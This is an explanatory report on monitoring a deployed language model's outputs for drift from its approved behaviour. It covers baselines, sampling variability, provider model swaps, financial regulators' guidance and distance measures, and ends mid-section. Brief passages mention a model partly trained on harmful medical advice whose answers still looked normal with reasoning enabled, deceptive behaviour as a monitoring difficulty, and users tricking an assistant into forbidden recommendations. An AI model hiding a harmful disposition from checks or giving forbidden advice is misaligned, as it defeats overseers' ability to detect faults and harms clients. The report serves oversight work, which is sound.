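# Monitoring a deployed AI model's outputs for departures from approved behaviour

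## What it means for a live model to depart from approved behaviour

Output monitoring means watching what a live AI system produces, without access to its internal workings, to find out whether it still behaves as it did when a firm approved it. Banks and investment firms have long done this for statistical models, such as those that score loan applications. Language models are harder to monitor because they write free text, can give two different answers to the same question, and are often run by another company, which can change the model.

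Outputs include more than text. A scoring model returns a number, and a payment filter returns a decision to block or release a payment. A language model that a firm has connected to other software also returns tool calls, which are structured requests to another program, for example to look up a balance or book an appointment. These all count as outputs because the firm can record them without seeing inside the model.

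Monitoring follows validation, the testing that a firm does before it puts a model to use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not cover generative AI, describes validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limits are. Approved behaviour is the behaviour that validators and compliance staff test and accept for a stated use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, that testing beforehand is not enough because it mostly happens in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and because AI systems may respond differently to the same input.

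### What a firm approves

When a firm records that it has approved "the model", its validators have tested a particular model version together with the standing instructions that accompany every request, the documents the system may search, the tools it may call, the settings, and the intended use. A change to any of these can change the answers.

A model's settings are easy to overlook, but they can affect safety. Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and the firm or the provider chooses whether they do. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without reasoning when a request omitted this setting, whereas its successor, Claude Opus 5, reasons by default. A developer who changes only the model's name in such a request therefore also turns reasoning on. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan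 (2026) deliberately trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, part of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked the same as those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A firm therefore needs test results for the setting it actually uses.

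The approval should also state the model's intended use, for a similar reason. An assistant that explains account fees well may handle complaints badly, and the Federal Reserve warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that the provider of a hosted language model supplies no behavioural specification to test against, so the firm using it has to write its own.

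In an invented example, an investment firm runs a client assistant built on a language model that it accesses through a provider's interface. The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and may explain products, fees and account procedures. The assistant must not make a personal investment recommendation, which means telling a particular client to buy, sell or hold a particular investment. The firm scores 1% of conversations, or 100 a day. Its approval tests gave the rates in this table.

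| What happened in the conversation | Rate at approval | Conversations a day at that rate | Expected in the daily sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answered | 88% | 8,800 | 88 |
| Assistant handed over to a person | 8% | 800 | 8 |
| Assistant declined | 4% | 400 | 4 |
| Assistant made a forbidden recommendation | 0.5% | 50 | 0.5 |

The last row overlaps with the others, since a conversation with a forbidden recommendation in it will usually also count as answered.

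These rates are the firm's baseline, the recorded measurements of approved behaviour that it compares with live behaviour. Drift is a lasting difference between live behaviour and the baseline, whatever its cause. Chishti and colleagues use a narrower term, behavioural drift, for unintended changes that can violate what an application needs. The wider meaning suits a firm monitoring outputs, because the firm will usually see a difference before it knows whether anyone intended it.

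The baseline includes errors, because the firm approved an assistant that breaks a rule about 50 times a day. Presumably it judged that rate tolerable or had other controls in place. Somebody should deal with a single forbidden recommendation as a breach, but it is not evidence of drift, whereas a rise from 50 a day to 150 would be. The daily sample of 100 conversations gives only limited information about the rate, since about 61% of samples will contain no forbidden recommendation at the approved rate.

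To compare live behaviour with the baseline, the firm has to reduce each conversation to a score. In the formal account given by Xie (2026) in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, the record of each interaction contains the prompt with its context, the response, and any feedback that followed from the user, a tool or the environment. A rule turns that record into a behaviour score, which can be a number, such as a rating for accuracy, or a category, such as "answered". The monitor then tracks the sequence of scores.

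*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, uses categories much like the first three rows of the table: answer, abstain, escalate, or authorise an action. It measures drift between two versions of a system as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

the probability that a request *x* ends in a different category under the new version. This picks up changes that daily totals hide. Suppose that 100 conversations which the old version would have answered now go to a person, and 100 that would have gone to a person now get an answer. The totals stay at 88% and 8%, but D is 2%. The measure misses any change within a category, as *RADE* acknowledges. A client who asks about a fund may get an explanation of its charges or an instruction to buy it, and both conversations count as answered. That is why the example needs its fourth row.

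### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model uses the longer text to compute the next probabilities.

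A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score z_i, the probability of drawing it at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose the assistant has written "With ten years until you retire, you" and the next word can only be "could" or "should", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature falls towards zero, the software picks "could" almost every time. This choice can matter a good deal because "could" leads towards a general explanation and "should" towards a recommendation. A related setting, top-P, removes unlikely tokens before the software picks one. In the example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-P of 0.5 leaves only the first two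 as candidates.

Some of the main providers no longer let developers set the temperature to zero, which is often the first step in older advice on testing language models. Google (2026) deprecated temperature and top-P in July. According to its guide to the models released that month, the interface ignores any value sent, and future models will return an error. Anthropic has rejected non-default values since Claude Opus 4.7. Even where a firm can still choose zero, small numerical differences in the provider's hardware and software can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, so repeated answers may differ.

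A single odd answer therefore proves little. In a small manual trial of several Claude models, Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt three to five times and found that some responses passed every check on one run and failed on another. D is also rarely zero, even between two runs of the same version. The approved behaviour is best understood as a set of frequencies. The firm needs to know how much those frequencies vary when nothing has changed before it can call a difference drift.

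### Where departures come from

Live results can move away from the baseline because of changes in the provider's model or service, the firm's own setup, the users or the outside world, but only the provider's changes can alter the model itself.

A provider can replace the model behind a name soon after releasing it. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October it has routed requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A firm that approved the older model in September and changed nothing has been using a different one since the switch. Google announced the change in its changelog, but *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) notes that the model's responses gave no sign of it.

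The provider can also keep the same model but change how it is served, through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Many providers sell "pinned" names, which are meant to refer to one fixed version. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of six companies and found that four offer such names. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind the name will stay the same, and its promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) says that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because a customer can name the model but has no setting in the interface that fixes the software serving it.

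Facchini also measured how much a model's behaviour can change under a pinned name. In September 2025 and again a year later, the study asked one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to decide how much to invest in a startup, 5,400 times each time. The prompts were byte-identical across the two years, and within each set only the founder's name and university varied. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but their advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. An advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years (p = 0.005), although no single one passed the strictest statistical test, and a repeat five weeks later found no detectable further change. This is good evidence that something behind the name changed, but Facchini says it is impossible to tell from outputs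 alone whether the provider served the same model differently or substituted another.

Changes by the firm affect the system around the model but not the model itself. For example, somebody might add "be as helpful as possible" to the assistant's instructions, and it begins to answer questions that it used to hand over. A new fee schedule in the document store or a renamed field in the account-lookup tool can have just as large an effect. The firm can find these changes in its own records if it keeps them.

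Changes in what users ask can produce drift even when no part of the system changes. Suppose the assistant hands over 5% of conversations about fees and procedures, and 35% of those with clients wondering whether to sell. If the first kind makes up 90% of conversations and the second 10%, it hands over 8% overall, as in the baseline. If markets then fall and the second kind grows to 30%, the overall rate rises to 14%, although the assistant treats each kind of question as before. The firm may still have a problem, because more clients are now asking the questions most likely to draw out a forbidden recommendation. But complaining to the provider would not help, because the model has not changed.

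Finally, an answer can become wrong because the facts have changed. For example, if the government raises the limit on payments into a tax-free savings account and nobody updates the firm's documents, the assistant will keep quoting last year's limit. Its outputs will still match the baseline, so a monitor that compares wording, length or the share of questions answered will not detect the error. Only a score that checks answers against the current limit will reveal the error.

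A bank that runs its own credit-scoring model mainly faces these last two causes. The formula stays fixed until the bank changes it, and the same application always gets the same score, so monitoring focuses on whether the applicants or the economy have changed. Xie observes that with language models, drift may also arise in the model, the search system, the tools, the feedback from users or the policy that governs refusals. A firm that buys its model from a provider faces all of these at once, and Chishti and colleagues warn that new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the serving system and chance can look alike to the firm.

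### How much a firm can see

What a firm can find out depends on its access to the model, which comes in three levels.

With text-only access, the firm sees the answers and tool calls that the system returned. This is the minimum level of access, and it is enough for every score in the example. But to estimate how likely the assistant was to write "should" instead of "could", the firm has to ask the same question many times and count how often each word appears.

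Some providers also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. If the probability of "could" falls from 0.6 to 0.5, its natural logarithm falls from about −0.51 to about −0.69, and a single response can show the change, apart from some numerical noise. A firm that sees only the text would need roughly 400 answers from before the change and 400 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Log probabilities don't show whether an answer is true or permitted.

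A model's internals are its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the values it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers can read certain traits from activations and track how they change. Kaplan calls this approach sensitive but notes that it requires access that outside evaluators of closed models and customers who use a model through an interface do not have. A firm has this access if it runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, on its own machines. Such a firm also decides when the model changes, so an update by the provider cannot be the cause of a departure. Xie still recommends basing monitoring on the observable record and treating internal readings as an optional refinement, because they are usually specific to one model and may not be available once a system is in use.

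## What financial regulators ask firms to monitor

Regulators in all the main financial centres expect firms to keep checking a model after approving it. They disagree about whether a language model falls under the same guidance as a credit-scoring formula. Much of what they have published is non-binding guidance.

### The US guidance for banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It shaped how US banks carried out model risk management, which is a financial firm's process for testing, approving, monitoring and challenging the models it relies on. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the revised guidance mentioned earlier, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2 and the OCC numbers Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's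 covering notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering.

In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies divide validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns how the developers built the model, including its design, its assumptions, the data they chose and the tests they ran.
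- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If a credit model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, this is where the bank finds out.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, activities or markets change.

This scheme is a poor fit for a language model that a bank uses through a provider's interface. The bank cannot inspect the model's design or training data, although the agencies accept benchmarking against other models where a review of the theory is impractical. Outcomes analysis requires somebody to judge the model's answers, because an answer about account fees is not followed by an observable outcome such as a loan default. The changes that the agencies list under ongoing monitoring are all external to the model. The agencies do not mention a provider altering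 the model while the bank is using it, though they say that the timing of validation depends on how often and how much a model changes.

The agencies leave each bank to decide how much monitoring a model needs, based on the kind of model, whether new data have become available, and the model's materiality, which depends on how heavily the bank's decisions rely on it and what it is for. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list it, follow its performance and watch for conditions that would make it matter more. A bank that has to use a model before finishing validation should consider restricting its use or watching it more closely. The agencies set no performance thresholds, but they suggest adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when its results stay outside the bank's own thresholds.

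The agencies accept that a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology behind a vendor's model, but say that the principles still apply. Sound practice includes learning what the bank can about the model's design, development data and performance, then monitoring whether it remains accurate, reliable and fit for its purpose. A bank that customises a vendor's model should document and evaluate its changes. These steps fairly describe what a firm using a hosted language model would need to do, although the agencies excluded such models.

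The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many models or complex ones, or that have moved beyond traditional community banking. The guidance is not binding on any bank, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

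### Does the exclusion of generative AI let banks off?

In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative AI (which includes language models) and agentic AI (systems that pursue tasks by taking actions) from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They add in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

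The guidance covers only part of some monitoring systems. Suppose a bank checks its assistant's answers for forbidden recommendations with two tools: a conventional classifier, which is a statistical model that returns the probability that an answer breaks the rule, and a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs. The classifier probably falls within the guidance, because the agencies keep non-generative AI in scope, while the model judge and the assistant fall outside it. A bank that followed the guidance literally would validate the classifier, the simpler of the two tools, but have no guidance for the model judge.

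Some bankers saw the footnote as a relief. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance for making room for responsible innovation, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article partly agrees, on the grounds that SR 11-7 suited statistical models that give the same output for the same input, and that uncertainty about how to apply it to language models had been slowing careful deployment. But not all of the industry had asked for an exclusion. In CBA (2025), a comment to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association said that the principles in the older guidance should apply to banks' adoption of AI, and asked regulators to clarify how.

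On the other reading, the footnote makes each bank responsible for building its own controls. The same American Banker article predicts that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors generative AI and who challenges the results. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks still have to face the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. The American Banker article's argument from a Government Accountability Office finding is weaker than it looks. The Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act despite its label as guidance, but that Act is about which documents agencies must submit to Congress, and its definition of a rule includes non-binding guidance.

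The second reading is safer. The guidance is non-binding for every kind of model, so excluding generative AI removes no enforceable duty, and a bank's general obligation to operate safely and soundly applies with or without the footnote. Banking regulators had also begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

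### The promised request for information and the OCC's framework

In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's notice included no questions or date, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued the request. They have meanwhile proposed new guidance on third-party risk, which matters to any bank that buys its model from a provider. They extended the comment period on 13 November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

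The OCC went further by itself on 4 November, when it issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots. In it, the OCC (2026) says that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is more applicable to generative or agentic models. The framework therefore fills some of the gap that footnote 3 left.

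Two of its ideas apply directly to output monitoring. First, the OCC suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, regardless of how technically sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By that test, the investment firm's assistant described earlier deserves close monitoring because it talks to clients, even if the underlying model is ordinary.

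Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Banks may also set their metrics and thresholds according to how variable they expect the system to be and how fast it changes. To cover rare events, the firm in the example would have to track forbidden recommendations separately from the share of conversations that its assistant answers.

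Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may also document what the system is designed to do and not do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. This comes close to a written statement of approved behaviour. None of it is compulsory. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC sets no expectations for banks in the framework and does not expect them to assess themselves against it. But banks can now read which topics an examiner may raise, so a bank preparing for an examination has good reason to read the framework.

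### The UK, Canada, Singapore and the EU

The US agencies define a model as something that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, also includes qualitative outputs in its definition, so an assistant that writes text can fall within it. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models.

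The PRA treats performance monitoring as part of independent validation and expects firms to test models against limits for acceptable performance. For vendor models, it expects a firm to validate its own use of the product and to monitor performance using its own outcomes. A provider's published test scores would not meet that expectation because they come from other prompts and other customers. The PRA's supervisory statement sets expectations rather than rules, but a firm in scope would need a good reason to ignore it.

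Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final Guideline E-23, *Model Risk Management*, in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated institutions, including banks and insurers. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods, so AI is in scope by default, unlike for US banks. OSFI treats monitoring as one stage in a life cycle that runs from the reason for building a model to its retirement, and it expects more effort for riskier models.

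In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on separate guidelines for AI risk management, which would apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover generative AI and AI agents. Under the draft, institutions would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI, assess how material each use is, and apply controls, including monitoring, throughout the system's life. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period starting when it issues the final guidelines. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

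The EU is the exception, because its AI Act (2024) is law. Among the uses it classes as high-risk is evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, though not detecting financial fraud. The Act splits monitoring between two parties:

- **The provider**, which develops the system or puts its name on it, must run a post-market monitoring system. This means actively collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, in order to check that it still complies with the Act.
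- **The deployer**, which uses the system in its work, must monitor it on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. The EU AI Act treats a financial institution as having met the deployer's basic monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The client assistant in the example would not be high-risk merely because an investment firm runs it, since explaining fees is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An assistant that helped decide who gets a loan could well be high-risk.

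The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The date changes only if Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, so lenders need to check the consolidated text of the Act for the current date.

### Investment firms

Securities regulators mostly treat AI as part of the business that a firm already has a duty to supervise. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US broker-dealers, requires each firm under its Rule 3110 to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), FINRA reminded firms that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to their use of generative AI. If a broker-dealer's AI assistant recommends a fund to a client, the firm is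 still responsible for the message even though no employee wrote it.

FINRA has also come closer than any of the bank regulators to describing output monitoring as this field practises it. In its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, it suggests that firms monitor prompts, responses and outputs to confirm that a tool still works as expected. The suggestions include keeping logs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. Tracking versions is useful, but Facchini's reading of providers' contracts showed that some of what shapes a model's answers can change while the version name stays the same. The report creates no new obligations, but Rule 3110 is binding, and a firm that had read the suggestions and monitored nothing might struggle to argue that its supervision was reasonable.

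The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no rule for investment advisers that is specific to AI outputs. In 2023 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Rule 206(4)-7 still requires registered advisers to have written compliance policies and to review them at least once a year. In its priorities for fiscal year 2026, the SEC's examinations division said that it would look at whether firms have adequate policies and procedures to monitor or supervise their use of AI, and whether what they tell clients about their AI is accurate. An annual review is too slow to catch a provider's change such as Google's switch of models.

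The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. The most relevant is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to monitor the outcomes that retail customers receive. Firms therefore need to do more than compare an assistant's outputs with its approved behaviour. If the approval tests never checked whether customers understood their charges, an assistant could match its baseline and still leave a group of customers confused, which would be a problem under the Duty.

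### What NIST found about the state of monitoring

These texts tell firms to monitor but give very little guidance on how. *NIST AI 800-4* (March 2026), by Rao and colleagues, helps to explain why. They began with 23 papers and expanded the set to 87 by following citations and suggestions. They also held three workshops in April and May 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments into themes, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

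The result was six categories of monitoring. The last column of this table gives a difficulty the report associates with each one.

| Category | Question for the firm | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logging across many machines and services |
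| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Capturing how people and AI influence each other |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Identifying deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Finding a way through complex policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Defining measures of benefit |

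Comparing live behaviour with a baseline belongs mainly to the first category, but it also involves the others. A forbidden recommendation from the client assistant is both a functional failure and a compliance breach, and it is also a security matter if a user deliberately tricked the assistant into making it. If three teams each own a category, each might reasonably assume that another is counting these incidents.

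Some gaps apply to every category. Organisations share too little information about data, model components and incidents, and they struggle to hire qualified staff and scale up monitoring quickly. Rao and colleagues say that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still at an early stage, and practitioners repeatedly asked them for more guidance. The open questions they list include how often to monitor and how much to automate instead of relying on people to validate results, which are two of the first decisions a bank has to make.

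The report records what experts and papers raised, so it cannot show how common a difficulty is or which monitoring method works best. It also covers AI in all sectors, and a bank with decades of experience in model risk management may be better organised than most. Still, a regulator can hardly prescribe a method for detecting drift when a standards agency finds no settled one.

### Who must monitor what

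| Text | Who monitors | What they monitor | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, Federal Reserve and two other agencies | US banks, mainly those above $30 billion | Performance of statistical models and non-generative AI | No |
| OCC examiner framework | Banks that the OCC supervises | Generative and agentic AI, including rare harmful events | No; it guides examiners |
| PRA SS1/23 | UK banks and others with internal-model permission | Model performance, including vendor models | Supervisory expectation since 17 May 2024 |
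| OSFI E-23 | Federally regulated Canadian institutions | Models, including AI, throughout their life | Supervisory guideline from 1 May 2027 |
| MAS guidelines | Financial institutions in Singapore | AI in use, including generative AI and agents | No; draft of November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, provider | Developer of a high-risk system | Performance and compliance over the system's lifetime | Yes; originally from 2 August 2026, postponement proposed |
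| EU AI Act, deployer | User of a high-risk system, such as a lender | Operation, on the basis of the provider's instructions | Yes; same dates |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US broker-dealers | Their business, including activities that use AI | Yes |
| SEC Rule 206(4)-7 | Registered US investment advisers | Whether compliance policies are adequate and effective | Yes |
| FCA Consumer Duty | UK firms with retail customers | The outcomes customers receive | Yes |
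| NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues | No one in particular | Six suggested categories | No; research report |

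## Turning an approval into a measurable baseline

Regulators expect a firm to notice when a model stops performing as expected, but they leave the firm to define what it expected. Suppose the validators approved the client assistant because it "handles fee questions well and refers investment questions to staff". Nobody can compare next month's conversations with that sentence. The firm first has to turn it into numbers, which takes five steps:

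1. List the behaviours that the approval depended on.
2. Choose a behaviour score for each one.
3. Run each test question many times under the approved conditions.
4. Store the whole distribution of results, along with the conditions that produced it.
5. Set a tolerance for each score.

### Behaviours and scores

The list should follow from the reasons for the approval. Answer length is easy to measure, but unless brevity was one of those reasons, a change in length matters only as a possible sign of some other change. For the assistant, the list might look like this.

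| Behaviour the approval depended on | Behaviour score | How the firm gets the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fee answers are correct | Correct or incorrect | A person or a model judge checks the answer against the current fee schedule |
| Questions about buying or selling go to a person | Answered, handed over or declined | A rule looks for the tool call that transfers the client |
| The assistant makes no personal recommendations | Present or absent | A classifier flags possible cases and compliance staff decide |
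| The assistant looks up the right account | Right or wrong | Software compares the tool call with the client's record |

A model judge's errors become part of the baseline, and running more tests will not remove them. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), adding more runs, questions and wordings reduces the chance variation from each, but does not reduce the effect of the scoring method.

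*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, fixed set of test questions that covers the core workflows and any past failures. The firm then checks new results for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal, and ignores harmless changes of wording. For the assistant, the set would include routine fee questions, questions from clients wondering whether to sell, and every question that drew a forbidden recommendation during approval.

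### Why one run per question is not a baseline

Suppose the assistant hands over the question "Should I sell my bond fund before I retire?" 90% of the time. A single test will probably show a handover, and the validators will record a pass. If the assistant answers the same question itself six months later, the firm has learned almost nothing, because an unchanged assistant would do that one time in ten.

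A few runs that all agree can also mislead. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) illustrates this with the same 90/10 split, where three runs all agree 73% of the time but eight runs do so only 43% of the time. A firm that ran three tests at approval and eight a year later would see agreement fall even if the system had not changed. The baseline therefore has to include the number of runs. Measuring rare failures takes many more runs. Fifty runs without a forbidden recommendation are still compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, and it takes about 600 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

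Even the strongest current models are less consistent than their headline scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model answered each of the 544 questions six times. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a group counted as correct only if the model answered all four questions correctly four times each. On the same measure, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

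Small error rates lower the score sharply under this stricter measure. A model that gets a question right in five runs out of six scores 83% on a single try, but if a tester picks four of those six runs at random, the chance that all four are correct is only 33%. On average, roughly half the shortfall that Kelly and colleagues found came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Validators need repeated runs to tell these two kinds of failure apart, because they can write a permanent failure into the approval as a known limitation but have to measure occasional failures as variation in the baseline.

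These results probably overstate the problem for a text assistant. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

Answers can still vary widely at a temperature of zero. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same request to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers became identical only when the company used software whose results do not depend on how the server groups requests. Hosted services do not guarantee that their software works this way. The temperature setting has no effect on some models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, according to the company's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

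The firm should therefore store the settings that its software actually sent and check whether the provider applies them. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Claude models even though the requests did not include that setting.

### From repeated answers to a distribution

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, describe a method for steps 3 and 4 that needs only the model's answers. The tester fixes the task, model, prompt and settings, then sends the request N times, each time in a fresh session with no memory of earlier runs. The tester then maps every answer to a standard outcome, so that different wordings of the same answer count together. If outcome *i* appears n_i times, its estimated probability is

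p_i = n_i / N.

The list of these probabilities is the distribution the firm stores. Without the mapping, it would mostly reflect differences in phrasing. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model 50 times to name the best music album in exactly 20 words. The answers used 23 different wordings, but all named the same album.

To compare a baseline p with a later distribution q, they use two measures. The first is total variation distance:

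D_TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|.

Total variation distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. Suppose the client assistant goes from answering 88% of conversations, handing over 8% and declining 4% to answering 82%, handing over 12% and declining 6%. The differences are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.06. This means that a net six in every hundred conversations have moved to a different outcome. Moves in opposite directions cancel out in this figure, so the firm should also compute the distance for each test question separately to detect them.

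The second measure is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

D_JS = ½ Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ_i q_i log₂(q_i / m_i).

Jensen–Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1, but its values aren't comparable with total variation distances, so it needs its own tolerance. The same move from 88/8/4 to 82/12/6 gives a divergence of only 0.005. An outcome that never occurred before gives the same divergence when it starts to appear in 1% of answers, although the total variation distance is then just 0.01. Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore more sensitive to new, rare behaviour, while total variation distance is easier to explain to the people who set the tolerance.

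Neither measure shows whether a change is good or bad. To judge that, Garcia-Lorite and Merino add up the probabilities of the outcomes the firm considers undesirable. If the firm can put a cost on each outcome, it can also multiply each outcome's probability by its cost and add the results to get an expected loss.

### The borrower experiment

Their financial test concerned a borrower who earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments. Under the rules in the prompt, a borrower is low risk if debt payments are below 30% of income and there are no missed payments, medium risk at 30% to 50% or with one missed payment, and high risk above 50% or with two or more. This borrower's payments are 40% of income, so the right answer is medium. The researchers asked gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model, in five wordings at temperatures of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.0, with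 100 runs of each combination.

The results depended strongly on the prompt's wording, even though the facts and rules stayed the same. When the model made a mistake, it rated the borrower as high risk, which could lead a lender to refuse a real applicant or impose stricter terms. Asking the model to review the ratio did not fix the problem, and some attempts to make the wording clearer made the results worse. A baseline measured with one wording of a prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave with another.

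One of the five wordings asked for the classification first and an explanation on the next line. In some answers, the model wrote "High risk", then worked out the 40% ratio in the explanation and corrected the classification to medium. These answers count as errors if the tester takes the classification from the first line alone, but the model scores 100% on this wording if the tester takes it from the whole answer.

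The right mapping depends on how the bank uses the answer. If its loan software extracts the first line, the bank will treat the borrower as high risk whatever comes after it, so the answer should count as an error in the baseline. If a loan officer reads the whole answer, the second mapping better reflects how the answer is used, though a hurried officer may still stop at the first line.

The way a question reaches the model also affects the answer. In the album experiments, the researchers told the model that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*. When they said this in a separate message before the question, the model still sometimes named that album. When they put the statement and the question in one message, the model never named it in 300 runs. Test questions should therefore arrive in the same form as live ones, with the same standing instructions and earlier messages.

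All of this comes from one small model and two tasks, so it shows that such effects exist but not how common they are.

### How much answers vary in financial tasks

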